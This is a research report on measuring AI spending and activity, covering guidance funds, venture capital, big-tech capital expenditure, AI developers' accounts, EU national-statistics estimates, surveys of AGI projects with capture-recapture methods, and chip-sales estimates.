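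Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a newer and much larger estimate. Its economy chapter reports that guidance funds put about $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of $7.7 billion a year. But the central government began promoting these funds heavily only around 2014, so most of the money probably came after that. If it all came in the last ten years of that period, the average would be about $18 billion a year, more than twice the 2019 study's upper figure for 2018.

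Both estimates could be roughly right, because investment may have grown after 2018 and AI firms can spend the money they receive on offices, marketing or products unrelated to AI. The $184 billion is the best recent figure for state-backed investment in Chinese AI companies, but it doesn't measure government research or military spending. Adding it to a one-year research budget would mix two decades of investment in companies with a single year's costs.

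### Converting prices

Most of these studies convert yuan to dollars at market exchange rates. This can understate what China gets for its money, because many things cost less there. For example, if a Chinese engineer earns the equivalent of $50,000 and an American doing the same work earns $100,000, a Chinese project that spends $5 million on engineers gets as much work as an American one that spends $10 million.

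The adjustment shouldn't apply to goods bought at world prices, such as imported chips. If the Chinese project spends $5 million of its $10 million budget on imported chips, that money buys the same amount as it would in the United States. The whole budget is then equivalent to $15 million there, not $20 million. AI projects that spend heavily on chips need a smaller adjustment than those that spend mostly on staff.

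Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a university defense research laboratory, argues that market exchange rates may be unsuitable for China's military, since many military goods are never sold on an open market and state-owned companies make many of them. Its own index of military costs gave a significantly higher total for China's 2020 military budget than other prominent methods. That index covers the whole military, including soldiers' pay and ships, so researchers can't apply it directly to AI. If the multiplier for AI research were 1.5, for example, the 2019 study's range would become $3.0 billion to $12.6 billion.

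### Notices that disappear

China's purchasing records are also becoming harder to check. Probasco and colleagues say that the requests they studied are no longer accessible online, and they don't cite individual documents because of their sensitivity. Other researchers therefore can't look up a request to see whether it concerned AI. CSET did publish its raw data on contract awards for the 2021 study, so anyone can repeat that count with a different definition.

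Removing award notices can also look like a fall in spending. A researcher who searched in 2027 and found only 600 of the 1,249 notices from late 2024 might conclude that the Chinese military had bought half as much AI as it really did. Saved copies, dated when they were collected, are the only good protection against this.

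## Company spending, venture deals and national statistics

Companies now spend far more on AI than the governments whose contracts they compete for. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) was $51.4 billion, more than the $46.0 billion the Pentagon requested for its whole AI computing program. Published totals for private AI investment range from hundreds of billions of dollars to trillions, mainly because they cover different things.

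| Measure | Period | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital for AI firms | 2025 | $258.7 billion | Money investors put into private companies |
| Capital expenditure of four large technology companies | 2026, expected | $720–740 billion | Buildings and equipment, for AI and everything else |
| OpenAI's costs | 2025 | $34 billion | What one developer spent on its business |
| Market forecast | 2026 | $2.52 trillion | AI hardware, software and services bought by anyone |
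| EU estimate from national statistics | 2023 | €257 billion | A calculated AI share of pay, research, equipment and other spending |

### Venture capital

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts venture capital investment in AI firms at $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61 percent of all venture capital. The data come from Preqin, a financial data company.

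The OECD identifies AI firms from Preqin's categories and from keywords in descriptions of what each firm does. It then counts all the money those firms raise, including money for offices, advertising or vehicles. From 2012 to 2022, the largest share went to companies working on mobility and self-driving cars. The $109.3 billion that went to "IT infrastructure and hosting" in 2025 is not a measure of data center investment alone, despite the category's name, because it includes money raised by model developers such as Anthropic and Mistral.

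CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) puts AI venture capital at $226 billion in 2025, or 48 percent of the $469 billion total. CB Insights counted $42 billion more venture capital overall than the OECD, but classified $33 billion less as AI. So whether AI firms received most of the world's venture capital that year depends on whose definition one uses.

Figures for recent quarters are also subject to revision. Crunchbase, another startup database, first reported $305 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $205 billion for the second, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It reported $159 billion for the third quarter, including $102 billion for AI, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The three quarterly totals add up to $669 billion, but *资本即产能* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites a Crunchbase total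 of $679 billion for the same nine months. Crunchbase had apparently added about $10 billion to the earlier quarters by October.

Revisions affect growth rates. The third-quarter total was 22 percent below the second-quarter total as first reported, but 25 percent below the updated one. The third-quarter total will probably rise too as late reports arrive. Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026) reports that the accounting firm KPMG already had a higher total for that quarter, $170.9 billion.

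A few deals can dominate monthly venture totals. In February 2026, startups raised a record $189 billion, but Lazarus (2026) reported that 83 percent went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo, a self-driving car company. OpenAI's round alone was $110 billion. A monthly chart therefore mostly shows when a few companies closed their deals.

Venture totals record when a company raises money, sometimes long before spending it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's securities filing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Counting its $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 as AI spending for that quarter would mean counting money that was mostly unspent.

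### Capital expenditure

Venture totals leave out what large listed companies spend on their own AI. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) adds up the capital expenditure of the four biggest spenders. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) gives Microsoft's quarterly figure.

| Company | July–September 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion |
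| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

The quarterly total was 84 percent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft's fiscal year starts in July, so the company calls this its first quarter. A researcher who matched the companies' figures by quarter number would put Microsoft's in the wrong half of the year.

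None of these companies says exactly how much of its spending goes to AI. Google said the "vast majority" of its spending was on technical infrastructure to support AI. Amazon said most of its 2026 spending was for AWS, its cloud business, but AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases. By Fitzgerald's figures, AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65 percent. The rest presumably includes warehouses and delivery equipment.

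AI's share of the four companies' 2026 spending would be about $438 billion at 60 percent and $657 billion at 90 percent. The difference between the two guesses is almost as large as CB Insights' total for AI venture capital in 2025.

Past spending gives a rough way to choose between them. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If none of that was for AI and their other spending has stayed the same, the remaining $480 billion of the 2026 total, or about two thirds, would be for AI. Some of the 2024 spending was certainly for AI, which would make the true share higher, while growth in ordinary cloud computing would make it lower. Two thirds is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't a lower bound.

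Capital expenditure can also leave out data centers that a company uses but doesn't own. Meta has a 20 percent stake in projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start leasing the buildings in 2028 and 2029. Other investors will pay for the remaining 80 percent, about $33 billion, so that money shouldn't appear in Meta's capital expenditure during construction. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, so the cut isn't evidence that it wanted less computing.

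At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion for leases that hadn't started and other obligations. The total is more than five times its expected capital expenditure for 2026, but it covers several years.

### What AI developers spend and lose

OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its 2025 figures public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Its operating loss, the amount by which operating costs exceeded revenue, was $20.92 billion. Its net loss, which also includes items such as changes in the value of financial contracts, was $60.4 billion.

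Costs are more useful than either loss for measuring AI investment. If OpenAI had earned $34 billion from customers, it would have had no operating loss but would have spent just as much on computers and staff.

Net losses can be especially misleading. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion on that revenue, apparently for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to a rise in the value of Anthropic's shares. The company had issued notes, a form of debt, that investors could exchange for shares. If notes worth $10 billion become exchangeable for shares worth $50 billion, the company records a $40 billion loss even though it pays out no cash.

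Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its 2025 operating loss was just over $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). A headline about an $80.7 billion loss is therefore almost useless for estimating what Anthropic spent on AI.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

Revenue figures depend on accounting choices too. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year. The next month Axios reported, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the $70 billion included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full. Without the adjustment, the figure was about $50 billion.

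Suppose customers pay a cloud company $100 to use an AI developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $30. Under gross reporting, the developer records $100 in revenue and a $30 cost. Under net reporting, it records $70 in revenue and the same profit.

Anthropic reports gross revenue, and the Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* argues that this inflates its headline figures compared with those of companies that report net. OpenAI's gross figure of $70 billion was therefore the fairer one to compare with Anthropic's revenue, and its net figure of $50 billion was the right one to compare with its own earlier net revenue. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly unchanged in two months. Comparing that with September's $70 billion would wrongly suggest that revenue had fallen by 29 percent.

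Annualizing can also produce large gaps between revenue figures. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in late May 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital, almost three times the $16.3 billion it apparently earned in the first half of the year. Both figures can be right because its sales were growing so quickly.

### What companies don't have to disclose

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish their revenue, research spending and capital expenditure. They generally don't have to disclose project budgets, the cost of training a particular model, or the share of capital expenditure that goes to AI. Private companies can disclose even less.

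Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how much information a securities filing can add. In June 2026, before the filing was public, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) rated Anthropic on five measures of business quality, three of which depended on disclosures that did not yet exist. PitchBook had to estimate how much existing customers were spending compared with a year earlier, and its estimates ranged from 140 to 170 percent.

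The filing replaced many of these estimates with the company's own figures. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, uses it to chart Anthropic's quarterly revenue against its computing costs from early 2025 to mid-2026, and finds that revenue now exceeds those costs. The filing also shows the company's cash and future obligations, and gives some evidence of how much AI is speeding up its research.

Reports on Anthropic's S-1 filing give three different totals for what the company has promised to spend. In September, Almazora put its computing bill at $518 billion. A month later, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlighted $441 billion of commitments, while Mowshowitz and Parekh both gave about $800 billion. The totals may cover different contracts, for example if some leave out agreements that Anthropic can cancel. A researcher would need to check the filing's notes before using any of them.

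Suppliers sometimes disclose more about a company's spending than the company does, so checking both sides of a deal can fill gaps. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $1.25 billion a month for computing, and that this became known through a filing by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. That rate comes to $15 billion a year.

### Following one dollar

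Suppose an investor puts $1 into an AI developer. The developer spends it on computing from a cloud company, which spends it on chips.

| What happens | Where it is recorded | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The investor buys shares in the developer | Venture capital | $1 |
| The developer pays the cloud company | Developer's costs | $1 |
| The cloud company buys chips | Capital expenditure | $1 |
| The chip maker receives the money | Chip maker's revenue | $1 |

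The four records add up to $4 of "AI investment", but only $1 entered the chain, and it bought $1 worth of chips. In practice, each company would spend some of the money on staff and electricity or keep it as profit. If the developer spent 70 cents on computing and 30 cents on salaries, and the cloud company spent 50 of those 70 cents on chips, the records would add up to $3.

Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Microsoft recorded that money as revenue, and some of it covered the cost of servers already included in Microsoft's capital expenditure. Adding OpenAI's costs to Microsoft's capital expenditure would therefore count some of those servers twice. Outsiders can't easily correct for this, because Microsoft may have bought the servers years earlier and used them for several customers.

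Double counting can also happen inside one company. Google says its servers generally last six years. If it spends $6 billion on servers, it records the full amount as capital expenditure at once, and about $1 billion as an operating cost in each of the next six years. A researcher who adds operating costs to capital expenditure counts the same servers twice.

The safest approach is to count money at only one point in the chain. A study of how much outside investors are risking on AI could count the shares and debt they buy. A study of the resources AI uses could count equipment and salaries and leave out payments between AI companies.

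### When suppliers invest in their customers

Some cloud providers invest in the AI companies that buy their services. In April 2026 Amazon committed to invest a further $25 billion in Anthropic, with $5 billion up front, according to InterCapital. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS, so some of Amazon's investment will probably return to it as cloud revenue.

If all $25 billion came back to Amazon, it would add $25 billion each to venture capital totals and Amazon's revenue without any money from outside the two companies. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier is paying for its own sales. But the $25 billion would cover less than a quarter of Anthropic's commitment, so most of the money would have to come from customers or other investors. Amazon would also have to build data centers to provide the service.

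These deals are now common. Huxiu reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made more than $40 billion of equity investments in AI in the first four months of 2026, and that cloud companies use investments to secure long-term contracts. It also reports that corporate investors accounted for 87.9 percent of the value of US venture deals in AI. That figure probably counts the full value of any deal in which a corporate investor took part, even if others provided most of the money, so it shouldn't be read as the share that suppliers paid.

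A supplier's investment can also make prices hard to interpret. A cloud company might charge a developer $10 billion for computing and invest $2 billion in the developer, or charge $8 billion and invest nothing. The developer pays a net $8 billion either way, though in the first case it also gives up some shares. The first deal produces higher figures for both venture capital and cloud revenue. Researchers measuring independent demand for AI should report such deals separately.

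### Market forecasts

The largest totals come from market forecasts. Gartner, a technology research company, forecast that worldwide AI spending would reach $2.52 trillion in 2026. The expected capital expenditure of the four big technology companies equals about 29 percent of that.

Such forecasts are mainly for companies that want to know how much they could sell. They include purchases that most economists wouldn't call investment, such as a month's subscription to an AI service. A forecast that includes both the servers a cloud company buys and the computing it sells from them has the same overlap as the chain above. The $2.52 trillion is a useful guide to the size of the market but a poor estimate of how much companies are investing in AI.

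### Estimating AI investment from national statistics

In September 2025, the OECD and the European Commission published *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025). It starts with spending across each EU country's whole economy and estimates how much of it is for AI, rather than adding up deals or company accounts.

The researchers first collect official totals for ten kinds of spending, such as software and research. They fill gaps with forecasts or data from similar countries. For example, they estimate the government's share of German hardware spending from the shares in Austria and Sweden. They then multiply each total by an AI intensity coefficient and add up the results.

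| Group | Wider spending it starts from | AI intensity coefficient | EU result for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Pay of information technology (IT) specialists | University places in AI programs, divided by the number of IT specialists | €101.3 billion |
| | Pay of university teachers | AI share of degree programs | €0.3 billion |
| | Company training | AI share of patents | €3.7 billion |
| Research and development | All research and development | Average of AI's shares of patents and scientific publications | €33.4 billion |
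| Data and equipment | Hardware, software and databases, telecommunications equipment | AI patents divided by IT patents | €95.4 billion |
| Other intellectual property | Company organization, brands and design | AI share of patents | €22.9 billion |
| Total | | | €257 billion |

French software is a good example. The published result implies that France invested about €91 billion in software and databases in 2023. The number of AI patents was equal to 20.7 percent of the number of IT patents, so the calculation is

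€91 billion × 0.207 = about €18.9 billion.

Fonteneau and colleagues assume that if a fifth of new software inventions involve AI, so does a fifth of software spending. This assumption could overstate AI's share, because companies can patent AI inventions that nobody buys, or understate it, because companies can use free, unpatented AI software.

As a check, they average the patent figure with the one they use for AI specialists, which is 9.3 percent in France. This lowers the coefficient to 0.150 and the estimate to €13.7 billion. The drop of more than €5 billion comes entirely from using a different but equally reasonable coefficient.

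### How sensitive is the result?

The alternative coefficients reduce the EU total by only 6 percent, to about €242 billion, but they leave unchanged the coefficient for IT specialists' pay, which makes up 39 percent of the total. That coefficient is one of the weakest in the study. The researchers had no direct figures for AI specialists in each country, so they used the number of university places in programs with AI content. Many of those students won't work in AI, and many people who do will have trained in something else. If the true coefficient were half as large, the original EU total would fall by about €51 billion, to €206 billion.

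That would be below the published range of €220 billion to €294 billion, which is probably much too narrow. The researchers get this range by raising and lowering each coefficient according to how much it varies between countries, but their formula greatly understates the uncertainty of small coefficients. For example, AI's share of patents averages 3.1 percent across EU countries, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the figures vary) of about 2.4 percentage points. Adding one standard deviation would raise the coefficient to about 5.5 percent. The researchers instead multiply it by 1 plus 0.024, which raises it to only 3.2 percent.

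The results for small countries can be impossible. Lithuania had more AI patents than IT patents, because the two categories have separate definitions, so its coefficient is 1.333. Its estimated investment in AI software is therefore €1.7 billion, which exceeds its total software investment of about €1.3 billion. Romania had no AI patents in the data, so its estimate is zero, but the alternative coefficients raise it to €1.4 billion.

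The method may also count some money twice. National accounts often use the pay of a company's IT specialists to estimate the value of software the company writes for itself, so a programmer's salary could appear once under skills and again under software.

There are errors in the other direction too. The researchers assume that IT specialists cost the same as average workers in the public or private sector, which probably understates their pay. They also leave out investment in energy. No one knows how far these errors cancel out.

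The estimates can also change over time because the patents change. Estimated spending on data and equipment fell in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, but the researchers attribute this largely to a fall in AI's share of patents, so the drop is weak evidence that companies were buying less AI.

The broad definition explains much of the difference from earlier estimates. European Commission researchers had put the EU's AI investment at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020. The new estimate is almost 13 times the EU's target of €20 billion a year by 2030, which suggests that the two don't measure the same thing, although OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* says the estimate largely meets the target.

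The method is more useful for comparing large economies, although differences in patent law still affect the results. For research, data and equipment alone, it gives about €314 billion for the United States in 2023 and €129 billion for the EU. The gap looks much wider in AI venture capital, of which US firms attracted $194 billion in 2025 and EU firms $15.8 billion, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Companies and governments in Europe evidently use a good deal of AI that venture investors didn't fund.

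Official figures should eventually improve. New international rules for national accounts, adopted in 2025, list AI as a separate part of software for the first time. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under these rules by 2029 or 2030. These estimates will probably be lower than current ones, because statisticians will value AI systems mainly by what they cost to make and will count training data separately.

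## Surveys of projects to build artificial general intelligence

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilization, has twice counted the projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, as people do. Spending totals don't show this number. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

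Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They are still useful for studying measurement because the 2020 team worked out what the first survey had missed, which the compilers of the Pentagon's 2021 inventory could not do.

### How projects got on the list

Baum used only openly published material. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2017 survey lists its sources as 11 technical survey papers, eight years of an AGI journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists of projects, and Google searches. The 2020 team used the same kinds of sources and added the startup database Crunchbase, the code-sharing website GitHub, and suggestions from readers of the first survey.

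The surveys included only projects that were working toward AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human intelligence) and had some public activity, such as a paper or a website update, within a three-year window. For the second survey the window was 2018 to 2020, so a project that publicly disbanded in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. AGI Brain, a small Iranian project, is on the list although its only visible activity dates from 2018 and 2019.

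Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that worked only on deep learning, the neural network method behind today's chatbots, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. They explain that there were too many such groups to check one by one, and that experts disagreed about whether the method could lead to AGI. They also left out Google Brain because it focused on AI for narrower tasks. Its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design that chatbots use, so the exclusions now appear to have missed important work, although the list did include OpenAI and DeepMind.

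Another 39 projects described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so. The researchers listed these projects separately and suspected that some used the term to attract attention. Including all 39 would have raised the total from 72 to 111.

### What the 2020 survey found

The researchers recorded seven attributes of each project.

| Attribute | Projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|
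| Institution | 39 private companies, 15 academic, 6 listed companies, 6 nonprofits, 3 government, 7 with no institution |
| Lead country | 32 United States, 5 China, 4 United Kingdom, 29 elsewhere, 2 unknown |
| Main stated goals | 38 benefiting humanity, 26 advancing knowledge, 3 profit, 18 unknown |
| Military links | 9 yes, 2 no, 61 unknown |
| Source code | 33 public, 5 on request, 34 unavailable |
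| Work on AGI safety | 18 active, 12 acknowledged the issue, 4 dismissed it, 38 unknown |
| Size | 30 small, 23 small to medium, 13 medium, 2 medium to large, 4 large |

Some projects had two types of institution or several goals, so those rows don't add up to 72.

The entries for goals depend on what projects chose to publish. Only three gave profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. The entries for military links have a similar weakness. Any link counted as a "yes", even a grant for basic research, but a project got a "no" only if it said it did not work with militaries. The survey found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but it excluded secret programs. Because the military links of 61 projects are unknown, the nine projects with known links are a minimum even for the projects on the list.

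### Did the number of projects grow?

Going from 45 projects to 72 is a rise of 60 percent, but nearly all of it came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their wider search to 2017 as well. They found 24 projects that Baum had missed and that were still active in 2020, plus one that had since become inactive, which brings the 2017 total to 70. Of those 70, 13 had become inactive by 2020, and 15 new ones had started:

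70 − 13 + 15 = 72

On this count, the field grew by 3 percent in three years. A second check gives a similar result. The 2020 list has 33 projects from the first survey and 39 that it did not include, 26 of which the team found through Crunchbase, GitHub and readers. Baum's original methods would therefore have found only 13 of the 39, for a total of 46 projects in 2020, one more than in 2017. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), a paper on the approach behind one of the 72 projects, also describes the surveys as showing little overall change.

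The recount may slightly understate growth. Six of the 70 projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later, perhaps because they were start-ups in "stealth mode". The researchers could add these to the 2017 total with hindsight, but they couldn't identify similar projects in 2020. They suggest there may have been about six, which would raise the 2020 total to 78 and growth to 11 percent.

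The wider search also made the shift from universities to companies look much larger than it was. Private companies ran 11 of the projects that Baum found and 39 of those on the 2020 list. In the recount, company projects rose from 32 to 39, while academic projects fell from 21 to 15.

Some definitions also changed between the surveys. The 2020 team used stricter criteria for counting a country as a project partner and added approximate staff numbers for each size category. These changes affected the project descriptions much more than the project count.

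Fitzgerald and colleagues call their count of 72 projects a lower bound because they searched only public material, mainly in English. This is a fair description of the number of projects, under their definition, that were active at some point between 2018 and 2020. The number running on any one day could have been lower, since some had already closed.

### One entry per project

The projects on the list range from apparent hobbies that occupy less than one full-time person to projects with more than 100 full-time staff. Each counts as one entry, as in the Pentagon's inventory, so a two-person project adds as much to the total as DeepMind.

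AIXI is a mathematical theory of an ideal AI that would need infinite computing power. AIXI and DeepMind are separate survey entries, even though AIXI's leader, Marcus Hutter, was working at DeepMind while on leave from a university.

An acquisition can also remove a project from the list. Maluuba, a Canadian AI company, dropped off after Microsoft bought it, though its researchers may have continued similar work there.

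Ignoring size also makes Baum's 2017 survey look less complete. It found 45 of the 70 projects now known, or 64 percent, but it found all six in the top two size categories. Of the 25 it missed, 15 were small, nine were small to medium and one was medium. If the five categories had average staffs of 3, 10, 22, 40 and 100, assumed values loosely based on the survey's size ranges, the projects it found would have had 947 staff and those it missed 157. The survey would then have covered about 86 percent of the people working on AGI.

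Staff numbers are only a rough guide to capability, as the researchers acknowledge. The survey classed four projects as large: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two academic efforts to simulate brains, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. A reader in 2020 could not have predicted from the survey's size data which of the four would soon matter most.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting only large efforts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts AI models by the computation used to train them. It forecasts rapid growth in the number of models above fixed thresholds. By the end of 2028, it forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold in the European Union's AI law, and 45 to 148 above a threshold ten times higher. If the threshold instead moves with the technology, and includes only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so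 far, the median forecast is nearly flat, at 14 to 16 new models a year.

### More recent lists

Later lists of AGI developers are much narrower. In *Who's Involved?*, Aguirre names nine companies that he says have stated an intention to build AGI or superintelligence. The list is undated but appears to be from early 2025. It includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, as well as Alibaba, which the 2020 team had searched carefully without finding an AGI project. Aguirre covers only companies, so the difference between the 2020 survey's 72 projects and his nine companies doesn't mean that most AGI projects have closed.

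FutureSearch, a forecasting company, discusses six "AGI" start-ups that each have billions of dollars, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. None of the six was on the 2020 list, and only Safe Superintelligence is on Aguirre's.

For the leading developers, records of resources are now more useful than a count of projects. *Leading AI companies*, last updated in November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI, attributes the world's most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". Epoch AI tracks the revenue, funding, staff and computing power of many of them.

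### Estimating what the lists miss

Fitzgerald and colleagues could check the 2017 survey because they had three more years of evidence. When later evidence isn't available, the standard way to estimate what lists miss is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later catch a second batch and count how many have marks. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) describes the same method for lists of people, where being on the first list serves as the mark.

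Suppose, with invented numbers, that list A has 60 AGI projects, list B has 50, and 30 are on both. List B includes 30 of the 60 projects on list A, or half. If it also includes half of all projects, then its 50 entries are half the total:

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists together name 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different projects, so the estimate is that both missed another 20.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies this formula to real records and gives four conditions for using it, but AGI projects can easily violate all four.

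The population must stay the same while researchers compile the lists. Between the two AGI surveys, 13 projects became inactive and 15 started.

Researchers must also match entries correctly. The project that Baum listed as CogPrime appears in the 2020 survey as OpenCog, and the Robot Brain Project used to be called Becca. In the invented example, if name changes hid five of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 60 × 50 ÷ 25 = 120.

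The lists must be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't affect a project's chance of being on the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when lists tend to include the same cases and too high when they tend to include different ones. It recommends using at least three lists so that researchers can test whether the lists are independent.

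Applying the formula to the two AGI surveys gives 45 × 72 ÷ 33, or about 98 projects. But the 2020 team started from Baum's list, so it was bound to find the still-active projects again, and the overlap is almost no help in estimating how many projects its search missed. The lists from Aguirre and FutureSearch have the opposite problem of too little overlap. They share one company, which gives 9 × 6 ÷ 1 = 54, mostly because FutureSearch was writing about new start-ups, while Aguirre's list consists largely of established developers. One of the six start-ups, Discovery Loop, was founded on the day FutureSearch wrote about it.

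Finally, every project must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Large projects are easier to find than small ones, so researchers should make a separate estimate for each size group if they have enough data. The French researchers similarly made separate estimates for groups of deaths when the two sources differed in characteristics such as age or region.

### Why the method can't find secret projects

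Separate estimates don't help with projects that have no chance of appearing on any list. *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda*, which used three rounds of counting, states that each member's probability of being encountered must be above zero.

Suppose the invented example has 100 public projects, which the formula estimates correctly, and 40 secret military projects that publish nothing. List A still has 60 entries, list B still has 50, and 30 are on both, so the estimate remains 100, although the true total is 140. With 4,000 secret projects, it would still be 100. Adding more lists makes no difference if they all come from public sources.

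Projects that are merely hard to find distort the estimate nearly as much as secret ones. Suppose the example includes 100 stealth start-ups instead of the secret projects, each with a 2 percent chance of appearing on each list. On average, two will appear on list A, bringing it to 62, and two on list B, bringing it to 52. They will almost never be the same ones, so the overlap stays at 30. The estimate becomes 62 × 52 ÷ 30, or about 107, when the true total is 200.

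Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, show that very different numbers of hidden members can fit the same lists equally well, so choosing a better formula alone can't fix this. They recommend estimating only the "observable population", meaning the members whose chance of appearing on at least one list is above a chosen minimum. For AGI, that would mean estimating the number of projects that a thorough public search could reasonably be expected to find.

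Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) go further in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, arguing that any such estimate depends on an assumption about how the unseen members relate to the seen ones, which the lists themselves can't test. They advise researchers who can't justify an assumption for their data not to publish an estimate. That advice seems right for secret AGI projects, because nobody outside them has grounds for assuming that they resemble the public ones.

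Of the 70 projects now known for 2017, six (about 9 percent) had no public presence that year. Researchers found them because they later launched websites. The 9 percent is a rough estimate of the share of start-ups and other private efforts that a survey misses because they are not yet visible to the public, but it excludes any project that stayed hidden through 2020.

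## Chips, electricity and data centers

A secret project that trains large AI models still needs chips, electricity and buildings. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a single company in Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI chips. The biggest data centers can draw as much power as a mid-sized city, and satellite images show their cooling equipment. Researchers can use this evidence to estimate how much AI computing exists, even when nobody discloses its purpose.

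Physical evidence is therefore a useful check on budgets and company accounts, but not a fully independent one, because estimates of chip output start from the chip makers' revenue.

### From revenue to chips

Chip makers seldom publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales describes how to estimate the number:

chips sold = revenue from a type of chip ÷ average price

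Nvidia had $102.3 billion in revenue from computing products in the year to January 2025. Roughly 80 percent of it, or $81.8 billion, came from its Hopper generation of chips. At an average price of $28,200, that would be 2.9 million chips. Epoch AI's more detailed, quarter-by-quarter model gives about 2.7 million for calendar year 2024.

The main uncertainty is the price, which depends on the customer and on how much other equipment comes with the chip. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024. At those prices, the simple calculation would give 3.3 million and 2.6 million chips.

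Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed shipment figures that can be used to check the method. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The combined total is only about 2 percent too low, so the model may be counting some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. That mistake would affect estimates of computing capacity more than the chip count, because one Blackwell has about two and a half times the computing capacity of a Hopper.

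Estimates for other makers are less certain. Google designs its own chips, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. For Huawei, the main Chinese maker, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. It says in *AI Chip Sales* that it is least confident about Amazon's chips. Most of its 90 percent confidence ranges run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times that estimate.

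### From chips to computing capacity

A count of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity because some chips are many times faster than others. Epoch AI therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides each chip model's maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips of that model.

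| Chip | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 551,000 | 551,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 416,000 | 83,000 |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 139,000 | 21,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 100,000 | 35,000 |

Google's chip sold three quarters as many units as Nvidia's leading chips but added less than a sixth as much capacity.

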